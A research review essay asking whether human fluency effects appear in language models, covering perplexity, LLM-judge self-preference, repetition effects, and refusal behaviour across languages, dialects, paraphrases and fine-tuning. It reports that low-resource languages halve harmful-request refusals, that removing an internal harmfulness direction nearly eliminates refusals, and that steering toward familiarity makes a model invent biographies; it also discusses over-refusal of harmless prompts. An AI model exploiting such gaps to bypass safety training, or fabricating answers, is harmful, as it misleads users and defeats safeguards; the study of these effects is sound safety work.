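Neither fluency nor perplexity measures truth. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) warns that a sentence can be fluent and still have the wrong meaning. Perplexity isn't a dependable measure of how well a text reads, either. In a comparison of short passages in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), perplexity was lowest for a passage made up of repetitions and one with very simple vocabulary and structure. It was highest for a well-formed passage that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound. Short passages also tend to have higher perplexity because the model has less context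 to go on. Two wordings of a request that differ in perplexity will therefore often differ in length or vocabulary, and either difference could affect the model's response.

In Unkelbach and Greifeneder's account of human fluency, a person has to experience ease, attribute it to the thing being judged and then interpret it. Perplexity corresponds to the first step at most. Researchers calculate it from predictions that the model normally discards as it reads a prompt. Some trace of how surprising the text was may remain in the model's activations and affect what it writes later. But there seems to be no direct evidence that a model treats its own ease of processing as a sign that a statement is true or a request is safe.

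Plain text has no equivalent of fonts or colours. Telling a model that a text was hard to read doesn't make the text any harder for it to process.

Unfamiliar wording may also make it harder for a model to tell true statements from false ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained classifiers to make this distinction using the internal activations of models from four families, then tested how well the classifiers worked as the statements became less like the models' training text. It concludes that the models' internal representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance to that text. If so, a model should more often mistake oddly worded true statements for false ones and false statements for true ones. The ease prediction, by contrast, is that oddly worded statements will seem *less* true, whether or not they are.

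### Do models prefer text they expect?

The closest test of the ease prediction comes from models that grade other models' answers, which developers use because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had models grade pairs of model answers from a collection of 33,000 conversations, in each of which a person had voted for the better answer. They then compared the verdicts with the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the graders, including newer models from Meta's Llama family, favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did.

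Most graders' preference for low-perplexity text was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. Wataoka and colleagues used this to explain self-preference, the tendency of graders to overrate their own answers. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, so a general preference for expected text would favour them. However, GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference, and the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities.

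The larger problem is that an answer's perplexity depends on the question. "Paris" has low perplexity after a question about the capital of France because the model has learned that it is the right answer. A grader that prefers low-perplexity answers may therefore be favoring the answers it would have given itself. To separate the effect of fluency from that of agreement, researchers would have to change an answer's perplexity without changing its meaning.

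Later work suggests that perplexity doesn't fully explain self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had graders check answers against specific requirements, such as whether a program passes a given test. They measured how often a grader passed answers that should have failed, and divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

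They also grouped answers by perplexity for nine graders. Among the quarter of answers that were most predictable to each grader (those with the lowest perplexity), the ratio was 1.48 for programming (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 for medical conversations (1.01 to 1.06) and 0.94 for following instructions (0.89 to 1.03). So graders still favoured their own answers on two of the three benchmarks, though only barely on the medical one. This is a rough comparison because answers within the same quarter can still differ in perplexity.

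Graders also tend to favour answers in English. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked whether this is just a preference for low perplexity, since models are usually trained on far more English than any other language. They gave seven models questions from a set of 11,478, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They told the models to ignore the language, but when the question was in English, most of them favoured the English answer.

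An answer can have high perplexity just because the grader would have phrased it differently. To reduce this problem, Zhou and colleagues rewrote the answers in each grader's own style and counted only the tokens that carried the content. Perplexity and preference were still only weakly correlated, at about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, one grader was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was in English.

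They then tried to predict each preference from perplexity alone, and again from perplexity plus the language of the answer:

preference = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in log perplexity) + (a separate amount for each language)

For the grader they report in most detail, adding the language helped most with Yoruba, which has little text in the training data, and much less with Chinese. Zhou and colleagues conclude that perplexity can't fully explain language bias. They acknowledge that their perplexity figures may be noisy, which would understate the role of perplexity and overstate that of language. Low perplexity probably explains some of the bias, perhaps more than these results suggest, but the bias against Yoruba is hard to explain by perplexity alone.

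### Familiar names and missing knowledge

All of this evidence is correlational. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) instead changed a familiarity signal inside a model and observed the effect on its answers. He asked Google's Gemma-4-12B, in Polish, to say in one sentence who each of 42 well-known, 42 real but obscure, and 42 invented athletes was. Gemma often declined to answer because it lacked knowledge, not because of possible harm.

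Brzezinka recorded Gemma's internal activations at the end of each question. He then subtracted the average for obscure and invented athletes from the average for well-known ones. The difference gives a direction that runs from "unfamiliar" to "familiar". As Gemma wrote its answers, he pushed its activations one way or the other along this direction. The table shows how often Gemma refused.

| Athletes | No change | Pushed towards "familiar" | Pushed towards "unfamiliar" |
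|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

When Brzezinka pushed Gemma towards "familiar", it fluently made up biographies of athletes it had no information about. Pushing it equally hard in random directions never produced a refusal and usually turned its answers into nonsense. The effect therefore depended on the direction, not just the size, of the push.

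The experiment shows that changing this signal can control refusals, but not that the signal normally does so. Brzezinka changed the activations throughout the answer, not only while the model was reading the question. He also calculated the direction from the same athletes he tested it on, and he tested only one model. When he left the activations unchanged, among well-known athletes Gemma mostly refused to describe those for whom its familiarity signal was weaker, but the signal barely predicted refusals for obscure and invented athletes.

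Familiarity also doesn't lead to the same behaviour in every model. Brzezinka found signals that distinguish real from invented names in three other families of models, but the model he checked from each family didn't refuse once in 1,600 answers. In a larger set of names, Gemma refused to answer more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities. A model's training seems to determine whether it declines to answer, regardless of its signals about the name.

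The signal also seems to depend more on the person being asked about than on the wording of the question. A classifier trained to read it from Polish questions worked almost as well when Brzezinka asked about the same names in English. On names it hadn't seen before, the classifier lost little accuracy with the Bielik models, which are trained mainly for Polish, but more with Gemma. Human fluency, by contrast, can come from the wording or appearance of a sentence as well as its subject.

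Gemma refused less often when a name was more familiar, which fits the ease prediction. But a model is more likely to have information about a person whose name is familiar, so familiarity is a good reason to answer a question about that person, though not to help with a harmful request.

### Repeated claims

Repetition makes statements seem truer to people. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it does the same for GPT-3, giving the same test to 1,000 people and to 1,000 runs of the model. Each person or run rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness, and then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first.

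Repetition raised the truth rating of a middling statement by 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, on a six-point scale, if the first rating was about something other than truth. It didn't raise ratings of interest, importance or cheerfulness for either. When the first rating was also about truth, repetition had no effect on people or GPT-3.

The match is striking, but GPT-3 had no memory of earlier prompts, so the second prompt had to list the statements it had already rated, along with the ratings. People had to rely on their memories. GPT-3 may have treated the list as relevant information, whether or not the statements had become easier to process. GPT-3's ratings also differed sharply from people's for some statements, even new ones. GPT-3 gave the highest possible truth rating to the claim that spiders have exactly six legs, which people rated 2.0 on average. It gave a lower rating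 than people did to the claim that the Ohio Penguins are a baseball team, with an average of 1.6 compared with 3.7.

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four newer but fairly small models using the same 100 statements. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds of four posts each. One post appeared in all five feeds, and the others appeared once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7, with the feeds still in its context. The table shows how much higher the models rated repeated statements than new ones, on average.

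| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma-3-4b shows a truth-specific effect like the one in people, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than any of its other ratings. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated statements higher on everything, most of all on importance. The researchers call this mere exposure, after the finding that people come to like things they have seen before. Llama-3.1-8B rated repeated statements only slightly higher on truth and lower on everything else. Repetition had no effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings and slightly lowered its interest ratings.

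The evidence that the effect in Gemma is specific to truth is weaker than it looks. Gemma's ratings of importance and sentiment also rose, by well over half as much as its truth ratings. In a separate analysis, Bouleimen and colleagues estimated the effect on a statement that Gemma would have rated 4 when new. At one of the two randomness settings they used, the estimated increase was 0.87 points for truth and 0.88 for importance. So even for Gemma, whether the effect is specific to truth depends partly on which statements the model rates.

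It isn't clear that ease of processing caused any of these increases. Repetition usually makes text more predictable to a model, so it should have lowered the perplexity of the repeated statement for all four models. If low perplexity were enough to make a statement seem true, GPT-5-nano should have shown some effect. Bouleimen and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, so they can't say whether the repeated statements were also more predictable to the models with larger effects.

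Other explanations are plausible. A post that keeps appearing in a feed may be popular, which is a fair reason to rate it as important. The surrounding posts also accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statements themselves. And some models may have been imitating how people respond to repetition, because their instructions were to act as social media users.

### Models that have read the psychology papers

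Language models learn from human writing, and *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they may pick up the reasoning shortcuts it contains. A model could therefore show a human bias by imitating people's writing, even if it has nothing resembling the process that causes the bias in people. This possibility complicates any comparison between models and people.

The text that language models are trained on also includes psychology papers, textbooks and popular books about famous experiments. A model that has read about an effect may reproduce it when a prompt resembles the original study, even if the effect isn't real. For example, two bestsellers repeat the claim that faint print improves reasoning, a finding that failed to replicate. A model told to play a student reading maths problems in faint grey italics might do better because it has read that such students do. This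 has not been established, but it suggests a useful control, which is to test models on findings that don't hold up in people. If a model reproduces such a finding, its agreement with other published findings is weak evidence that it works the way people do.

A second experiment by Griffin and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell. They used GPT-3 to simulate a published study in which 7,286 people in 15 countries read different versions of a news story about the economy. Blaming immigrants made the story slightly less persuasive to people, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, although the original researchers had expected the opposite. It also made the story less persuasive in GPT-3, but by 0.93 points.

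GPT-3's training data might have included the published study, or GPT-3 might have learned from other writing how people react to such stories. If it was just repeating the study, it should probably have reproduced the other results too. But it didn't reproduce the finding that blaming immigrants or politicians had a stronger effect on readers' desire to act if they felt they had been treated unfairly in life.

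Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether models still agree with people when familiar material changes. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's across 464 scenarios taken from psychology papers. Schröder and colleagues greatly changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. They then asked 374 people and four models to rate either the original or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The table gives some of the average ratings from people and GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models.

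| Scenario | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him (reworded: to shave him) | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners (reworded: rightfully convicted) | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats (reworded: rats) | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

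All four models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's on the original scenarios (0.97 to 0.99), but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. The rewording changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.18 for Llama-3.1-70B. Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, changed its ratings by 1.25 points and agreed with people no better than the original Llama.

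Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise based on how similar texts look rather than how similar their meanings are. That fits GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people. The claim is too strong for Llama, which reacted to many of the changes. Some of the reworded scenarios are also bizarre, such as one about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. The instructions said that strange wording was not a mistake, but a model might still have read "shave" as a misprint for "shame".

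All four models are also old, and newer ones may handle such details better. The results still show that a model can match people's judgments on published scenarios without matching them on new ones. They don't show that the models had memorised the published scenarios, because the models could have learned from similar scenarios in other writing.

Testing models on new statements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Bouleimen and colleagues used statements that aren't available online, so the models were unlikely to have been trained on them word for word. But the training data could still have included descriptions of the repetition effect, and a prompt that repeats a claim and then asks whether it is true looks much like a classic experiment on that effect. Researchers can make imitation less likely by giving the model an ordinary task, such as a direct request it can either help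 with or refuse, instead of asking it to play a person or rate statements on a scale.

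## Do models refuse differently when a request is worded in an unfamiliar way?

If the ease prediction is right, models should refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often when the wording is unfamiliar. If the effort prediction is right, they should refuse harmful requests more often and harmless ones less often. Researchers can test both predictions by sending a model the same requests in familiar and unfamiliar wording and counting its refusals.

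Translating a request changes its wording more than anything else does. Low-resource languages have little text in a model's training data, so almost any sentence in one is less familiar to the model than its English equivalent. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three fairly small open models in 23 languages, which they sorted by share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Ten languages, including English, Polish and Japanese, each had more than 1% and counted as high-resource. Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba each had less than 0.1% and counted as low-resource.

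In each language, every model received 572 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, most of them machine translations from English. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table shows averages across the three models.

| Languages | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource (10) | 87.9% | 1.1% |
| Medium-resource (7) | 78.9% | 1.7% |
| Low-resource (6) | 43.9% | 9.8% |

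The models refused more harmless requests in low-resource languages, as the ease prediction implies, but they refused only half as many harmful ones, which contradicts both predictions.

The true refusal rate for harmful requests in low-resource languages may be lower than 43.9%. When people checked 600 of the answers in these languages, they found that 32 of the 146 that GPT-4o-mini had labeled as refusals were not refusals. The rise in refusals of harmless requests is partly due to Yoruba. Without it, the low-resource refusal rate falls to 6.5% for harmless requests and stays the same for harmful ones.

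### Sensitivity and threshold

A model might refuse fewer harmful requests because it is worse at telling them from harmless ones, or because it needs stronger evidence of harm before it refuses. Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every request produces some evidence of harm. The amount of evidence follows a bell curve for harmful requests and another bell curve, with a lower average, for harmless ones. The model refuses when the evidence passes a threshold.

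Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between them, and a positive value means the model leans towards helping. The ease prediction is that unfamiliar wording lowers c, and the effort prediction is that it raises d′.

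For the low-resource languages, H is 0.439 and F is 0.098, so z(H) is about −0.15 and z(F) about −1.29. Then d′ is −0.15 + 1.29 = 1.14, and c is (0.15 + 1.29) / 2 = 0.72. The table compares these values with those for the high-resource languages and gives the same calculation for each model.

| Model | d′, high-resource | d′, low-resource | c, high-resource | c, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
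| All three, pooled | 3.47 | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.43 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.72 | 1.81 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.49 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.01 |

Sensitivity fell by about two thirds overall. The threshold for refusing moved much less, and it moved towards helping in all three models, the opposite of what the ease prediction implies. A higher threshold alone could not have produced these results. If sensitivity had stayed at 3.47 and the threshold had risen until the models refused only 43.9% of harmful requests, they would have refused about one harmless request in 7,000, but they refused about one in ten.

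These figures are calculated from pooled rates, but d′ varies widely across individual combinations of model and language. It ranges from −0.10 for Qwen in Amharic, where Qwen refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones, to 3.42 for Gemma in Swahili, nearly as high as Gemma's pooled figure for high-resource languages. Because z is nonlinear, d′ calculated from average rates also isn't the average of the separate d′ values.

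A model may also refuse some harmless requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as being unable to understand a request in Yoruba. If harm-based refusals had stayed at 1.1% of harmless requests, d′ would be about 2.15 and c about 1.23. Sensitivity would still have fallen, but the threshold would have moved much further. We can't tell from refusal rates alone how much of the change comes from sensitivity and how much from the threshold.

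### The harmfulness direction

Aziz and colleagues therefore looked inside the models. As a model reads a request, each of its layers represents the text as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful requests in the high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other. Brzezinka built his familiarity signal from athletes' names in the same way. The result here is a harmfulness direction, a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests:

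v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

score = h · v

Here μ_H and μ_N are the averages for harmful and harmless requests, and the vertical bars mean the length of the difference between them. The vector h contains the activations at the end of a new request. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in h and v and adding the results.

Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Dividing their difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average scores 1.4. A new request with activations (2, 3) scores 3.6, a little closer to the harmless average.

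The researchers then tested whether the direction from high-resource languages also separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the models rarely refused. Harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but they still mostly scored higher than harmless requests.

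Aziz and colleagues also changed the score to test whether it influences what the model does. In one test they removed the harmfulness direction by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it, which in the example would cut the score from 3.6 to 0. Refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages fell almost to zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. In another test they added some of the direction. Qwen then refused more harmful requests in low-resource languages, but it needed a larger addition than in high-resource ones. The direction therefore affects refusals. Both tests require access to a model's internal computation.

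The paper's title still overstates the result. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. That is a lower limit for most of the languages, but it is much closer to the models' d′ of 1.14 in low-resource languages than to their 3.47 in high-resource ones. Some of the information about harm may have been lost before it could affect the models' responses.

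An attempted repair supports the same conclusion. The researchers built a classifier from the internal signal and adjusted it using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. When the classifier labelled a request harmful, they added the harmfulness direction; otherwise, they removed it. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.8% to 12.7%. I calculate, as above, that d′ rises only from 1.14 to 1.59, which closes about a fifth of the gap with high-resource languages.

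The description "action failures" suits Qwen's remaining failures better than Gemma's. In Qwen, about two thirds were requests that the classifier had labelled harmful, but the model still didn't refuse them after the researchers added the direction. In Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless, so the signal was too weak.

The harmfulness direction may also be less independent of language than these tests suggest. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) studied the same three models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. In the later layers of Llama and Qwen, features related to safety pointed in similar directions to features that identify the language. In Gemma the two kinds were largely separate. This separation may be related to Gemma keeping the most sensitivity in low-resource languages, but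 three models are too few to establish a link, and the paper's eight languages included none of the six low-resource ones.

### Recognition without refusal

A model can also stop refusing harmful requests in familiar wording after developers customise it by training it further on ordinary, harmless data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 such fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, and 84 of them had a compliance rate on harmful requests at least ten percentage points higher than the original model's. For example, the original Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank, and so did a version trained on maths problems, but a version trained on general instructions complied.

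The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using each original model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked about as well as before in all 138 versions, with an AUC of at least 0.9987, even in a version that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

A few tokens later, however, just before the answer begins, the probe placed harmful requests closer to harmless ones. In versions that refused less, it typically kept only 38% of its original separation between the two, compared with 87% in the other versions. The more a version's compliance had risen, the less separation remained (a rank correlation of −0.87).

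Some change at that point is unsurprising, because all the extra training teaches a model how to begin its answers. A probe for request length also got worse there, but its accuracy followed the changes in refusal much less closely. Cao and colleagues note that a probe shows what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it.

The requests were identical before and after the extra training, so unfamiliar wording can't explain why the models refused less. If a model's activations separate harmful from harmless requests but it fails to refuse the harmful ones, that alone doesn't show that the text was hard to process.

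### Harmless prompts in other languages

The ease prediction implies that models refuse harmless prompts more often in less familiar languages. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found the opposite in GPT-5.2. They gave it 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", in English and in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 in English and none in Swahili. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed all of them in both languages.

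About 60% of GPT-5.2's refusals were for sentences about race or ethnicity. It refused 17.8% of the sentences about a Black person, for example. Zhang and colleagues call these false refusals because the sentences are neutral, and they suggest that particular English words triggered them. But 43% of GPT-5.2's English completions contained a stereotype, so refusing to complete such a sentence is not obviously a mistake. The Swahili versions also contained translation errors, including an invented word for "Sikh".

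Other models do refuse many harmless prompts in less familiar languages. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models on 125 harmless prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. An early version of Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 33.6% in Hindi. These figures seem to give the ease prediction only weak support, because they come from a list of the ten highest rates, which has no English figures for comparison. In addition, Qwen's highest rate was in Hindi, one of the better-represented languages in the study. Both models are old and small, and may have declined some prompts because they couldn't understand them.

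A broader comparison suggests that unfamiliar wording doesn't consistently raise or lower refusal rates. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models 768 requests in eight languages, including Hindi and Swahili. Three quarters of the requests asked for help with gaining power or taking it away from someone, and the rest were ones that models might decline for other reasons. Most models refused much more in some languages than in others, but those languages differed from model to model, and the differences largely cancelled out on average. If unfamiliar wording generally made models refuse more, they should have tended to do so in the same languages.

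### Gaps in safety training

Safety training could explain many of these results without involving ease of processing. If a developer's examples of refusals are mostly in English, the model has had less training in refusing in other languages. That would explain why models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, and why GPT-5.2's refusals of sentences about race disappeared in Swahili. The fine-tuning experiments make this more plausible, because they show that training can change how often a model refuses while leaving its internal signal of harm largely intact.

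Differences between high-resource languages also suggest that refusal depends on more than the amount of ordinary text in a language. In the experiments by Aziz and colleagues, Llama refused 57% of harmful requests in Japanese and 81% in Polish. The gap was only about seven points in Qwen and five in Gemma. Llama's larger gap seems to come from something in its training rather than from Japanese itself.

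Poor understanding explains better than gaps in safety training why models refused more harmless requests in Yoruba, and it could also account for some of the missing refusals of harmful requests. Languages with little ordinary text usually have few safety examples too, so comparing languages can't fully separate the two causes. An experiment could separate them by adding refusal examples in one low-resource language, leaving the ordinary training text unchanged, and checking whether refusals recover. The repair with 64 examples per language didn't test this, because the researchers used the examples to adjust a separate classifier and never retrained the model.

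### Dialects

Changing the dialect of an English request avoids some of these problems. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models, Qwen-3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, to complete sentences from Wikipedia. In some prompts the user stated an identity in standard English, for example as a Black man who works as a sales executive. In others the user gave no identity but wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English or in Singlish, the English of Singapore. Qwen never refused. For Gemma, they report that dialect reduced the chance of a refusal almost to zero.

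This comparison changes two things at once, because the prompts in dialect also left out the stated identity. The plain prompts are a better baseline, since they were in standard English and mentioned no identity. Out of 2,219 prompts of each kind, Gemma evaded 95 of the plain ones, 116 in African American Vernacular English, 16 in Singlish, and 630 in which the user said he was Black. Stating an identity seems to have made far more difference than dialect, and the two dialects differed from standard English in opposite directions.

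Gemma rarely refused because of possible harm. Of the 1,743 responses that the researchers counted as refusals, only 38 cited a policy or declined outright. In the others, Gemma avoided the task, such as by asking for the full prompt. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions themselves with help from a language model, so the results may not apply to people who speak these dialects.

Models do respond to dialect in other judgments. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American Vernacular English, each paired with a standard English version. Models rated the dialect versions worse on traits such as intelligence and politeness, and the gap generally grew when the two versions appeared side by side.

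That resembles the discrepancy account of human fluency, in which ease matters most when it contrasts with something else. But naming the dialect in the prompt also widened the gap, and that doesn't make a tweet harder to process. Learned stereotypes explain both results more simply. The study also measured opinions of the tweets, and a low politeness rating doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal.

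### Paraphrases

Paraphrases come closest to testing the ease prediction, because they change the wording but keep the language and, ideally, the meaning the same. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 prompts. They started with 2,000 prompts that sound risky but are meant to be harmless, and generated five paraphrases of each. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen2.5-7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B. Models also refused some prompts while accepting others with similar meanings.

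The researchers gave each refused prompt a confusion score by comparing it with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. Half of the score depends on perplexity, the measure of how improbable a text is to the model. For an accepted prompt a and a refused prompt r, they used:

|PPL(a) − PPL(r)|

They then rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. The difference is 40 whether the refused prompt has a perplexity of 60 and the accepted one 20, or the other way around. The ease prediction fits the first case and contradicts the second, but both add the same amount to the confusion score. A high score therefore can't show whether models refuse the less expected wording.

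Researchers could fix this by subtracting the accepted prompt's perplexity from the refused prompt's and keeping the sign. A positive average would support the ease prediction. They would also need to compare pairs of accepted prompts, because any two paraphrases differ somewhat in perplexity even when a model treats them alike.

ParaGuard has other weaknesses as a test of wording. The researchers required only moderate similarity between a paraphrase and its original, so some paraphrases may ask for something slightly different. They also kept prompts that automatic safety checks placed in the middle of the scale, which means some refusals may be reasonable.

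Alarming words may matter more than unusual ones. Among paraphrases close in meaning to the original but worded differently, Mistral-7B refused 9.8% of those that looked riskier to the safety checks and 6.4% of those that looked safer. This fits Xue and colleagues' explanation that models learn to associate refusals with particular phrases. But the difference comes from about 18 refusals in one group and 11 in the other, so it could easily be due to chance.

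### Moral verdicts in different languages

Models also judge moral questions differently in different languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 13 open models with those of people in six languages. It used the F1 score, which is 1 when a model matches people's verdicts perfectly. On dilemmas that native speakers had judged in their own language, the models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi. One model's explanations varied much less between languages, and were mostly based on outcomes in every language except Hindi.

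A low score shows that a model disagrees with people but not whether it tends to be harsh or lenient, so it is closer to the fall in sensitivity than to a change in threshold. The scores also aren't perfectly comparable, since people may agree with one another more in some languages than in others.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave models everyday dilemmas from Reddit and from a Chinese collection, and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly. Models generally gave more lenient verdicts when both the story and their reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English. If English is the easier language for most of these models, the ease prediction implies that acts should seem less wrong in English, which is the opposite of this result.

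The researchers also varied the language of the story and the language of the reasoning separately, for example by presenting an English story and telling the model to reason in Chinese. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the share of guilty verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the language of the story shifted it by 3.5 points. The results for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same. Unfamiliar wording in the story therefore seems to matter less than the language the model reasons in.

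However, the two changes reversed roughly similar numbers of individual verdicts, and for four of the nine models, changing the story's language reversed clearly more verdicts on the Chinese dilemmas. Changing the story's language probably produced a smaller average shift because it made some verdicts harsher and others more lenient, and these shifts partly cancelled out.

Li and colleagues note that people also tend to judge some wrongdoing more leniently in a foreign language, but they acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. Chinese is hardly a foreign language for the study's Chinese-developed models. The models' reasoning was also much shorter in Chinese, and the instruction to reason in Chinese told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which could lead it to imitate how Chinese speakers judge. When the researchers told models to answer in Chinese while applying English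 moral standards, the effect shrank but didn't disappear.

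## Does a crowded or demanding prompt weaken a model's refusals?

The same request can come with a second task, a long document or a picture, and any of these could act as a cognitive load on the model.

The predicted effect of load on refusals depends on whether refusing is more like a fast rule or a deliberate check. Under load, a fast rule should still block harmful requests and only add false refusals, while a deliberate check should let more harmful requests through. Because the theory fits either result, it doesn't predict which one will occur.

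To make a prediction, researchers need other evidence about whether refusals come from a fast rule or a deliberate check. There is a little evidence for each. An ordinary model has largely committed to refusing or complying by the first words of its reply, which suggests a fast rule, but some models refuse harmful requests more often when they reason for longer, which suggests a deliberate check. Models might also do both, using the rule for obvious harm and the check for hidden harm.

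### What a second task costs

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, built CogLoadBench, a benchmark that measures how much a problem's presentation affects a model's accuracy. They borrowed a distinction from educational psychology between intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the task, and extraneous load, which comes from its presentation. They changed only the surroundings or layout of each problem.

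The experiments tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on maths word problems, chains of linked statements, and analogies that follow a hidden rule. Some prompts added a second task: keeping a three-word sequence in mind, counting a keyword, or doing arithmetic. Others shuffled the statements, either within each problem or across several problems in the same prompt. The table shows average accuracy, with a separate baseline for each kind of change.

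| Presentation | Maths | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second task | 88.3% | 97.2% | 45.0% |
| Remember three words | 88.5% | 95.9% | 38.5% |
| Count a keyword | 82.2% | 94.8% | 40.8% |
| Do arithmetic | 85.1% | 94.3% | 38.6% |
| Statements in order | 89.5% | 97.9% | 49.7% |
| Shuffled within each problem | 76.3% | 95.4% | 29.0% |
| Shuffled across problems | 55.1% | 83.7% | 18.5% |

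The second tasks lowered scores by at most about six points, while shuffling lowered them by between 14 and 34 across problems. The word sequence is the closest match to the dots used in human experiments, and it had no effect on maths scores. A person has to remember the dots after they disappear, but the three words stay in the prompt, where the model can still attend to them. Shuffling is a less clear case of load because the model has to reassemble the problem before solving it, which arguably makes the task itself harder even though the answer stays the same.

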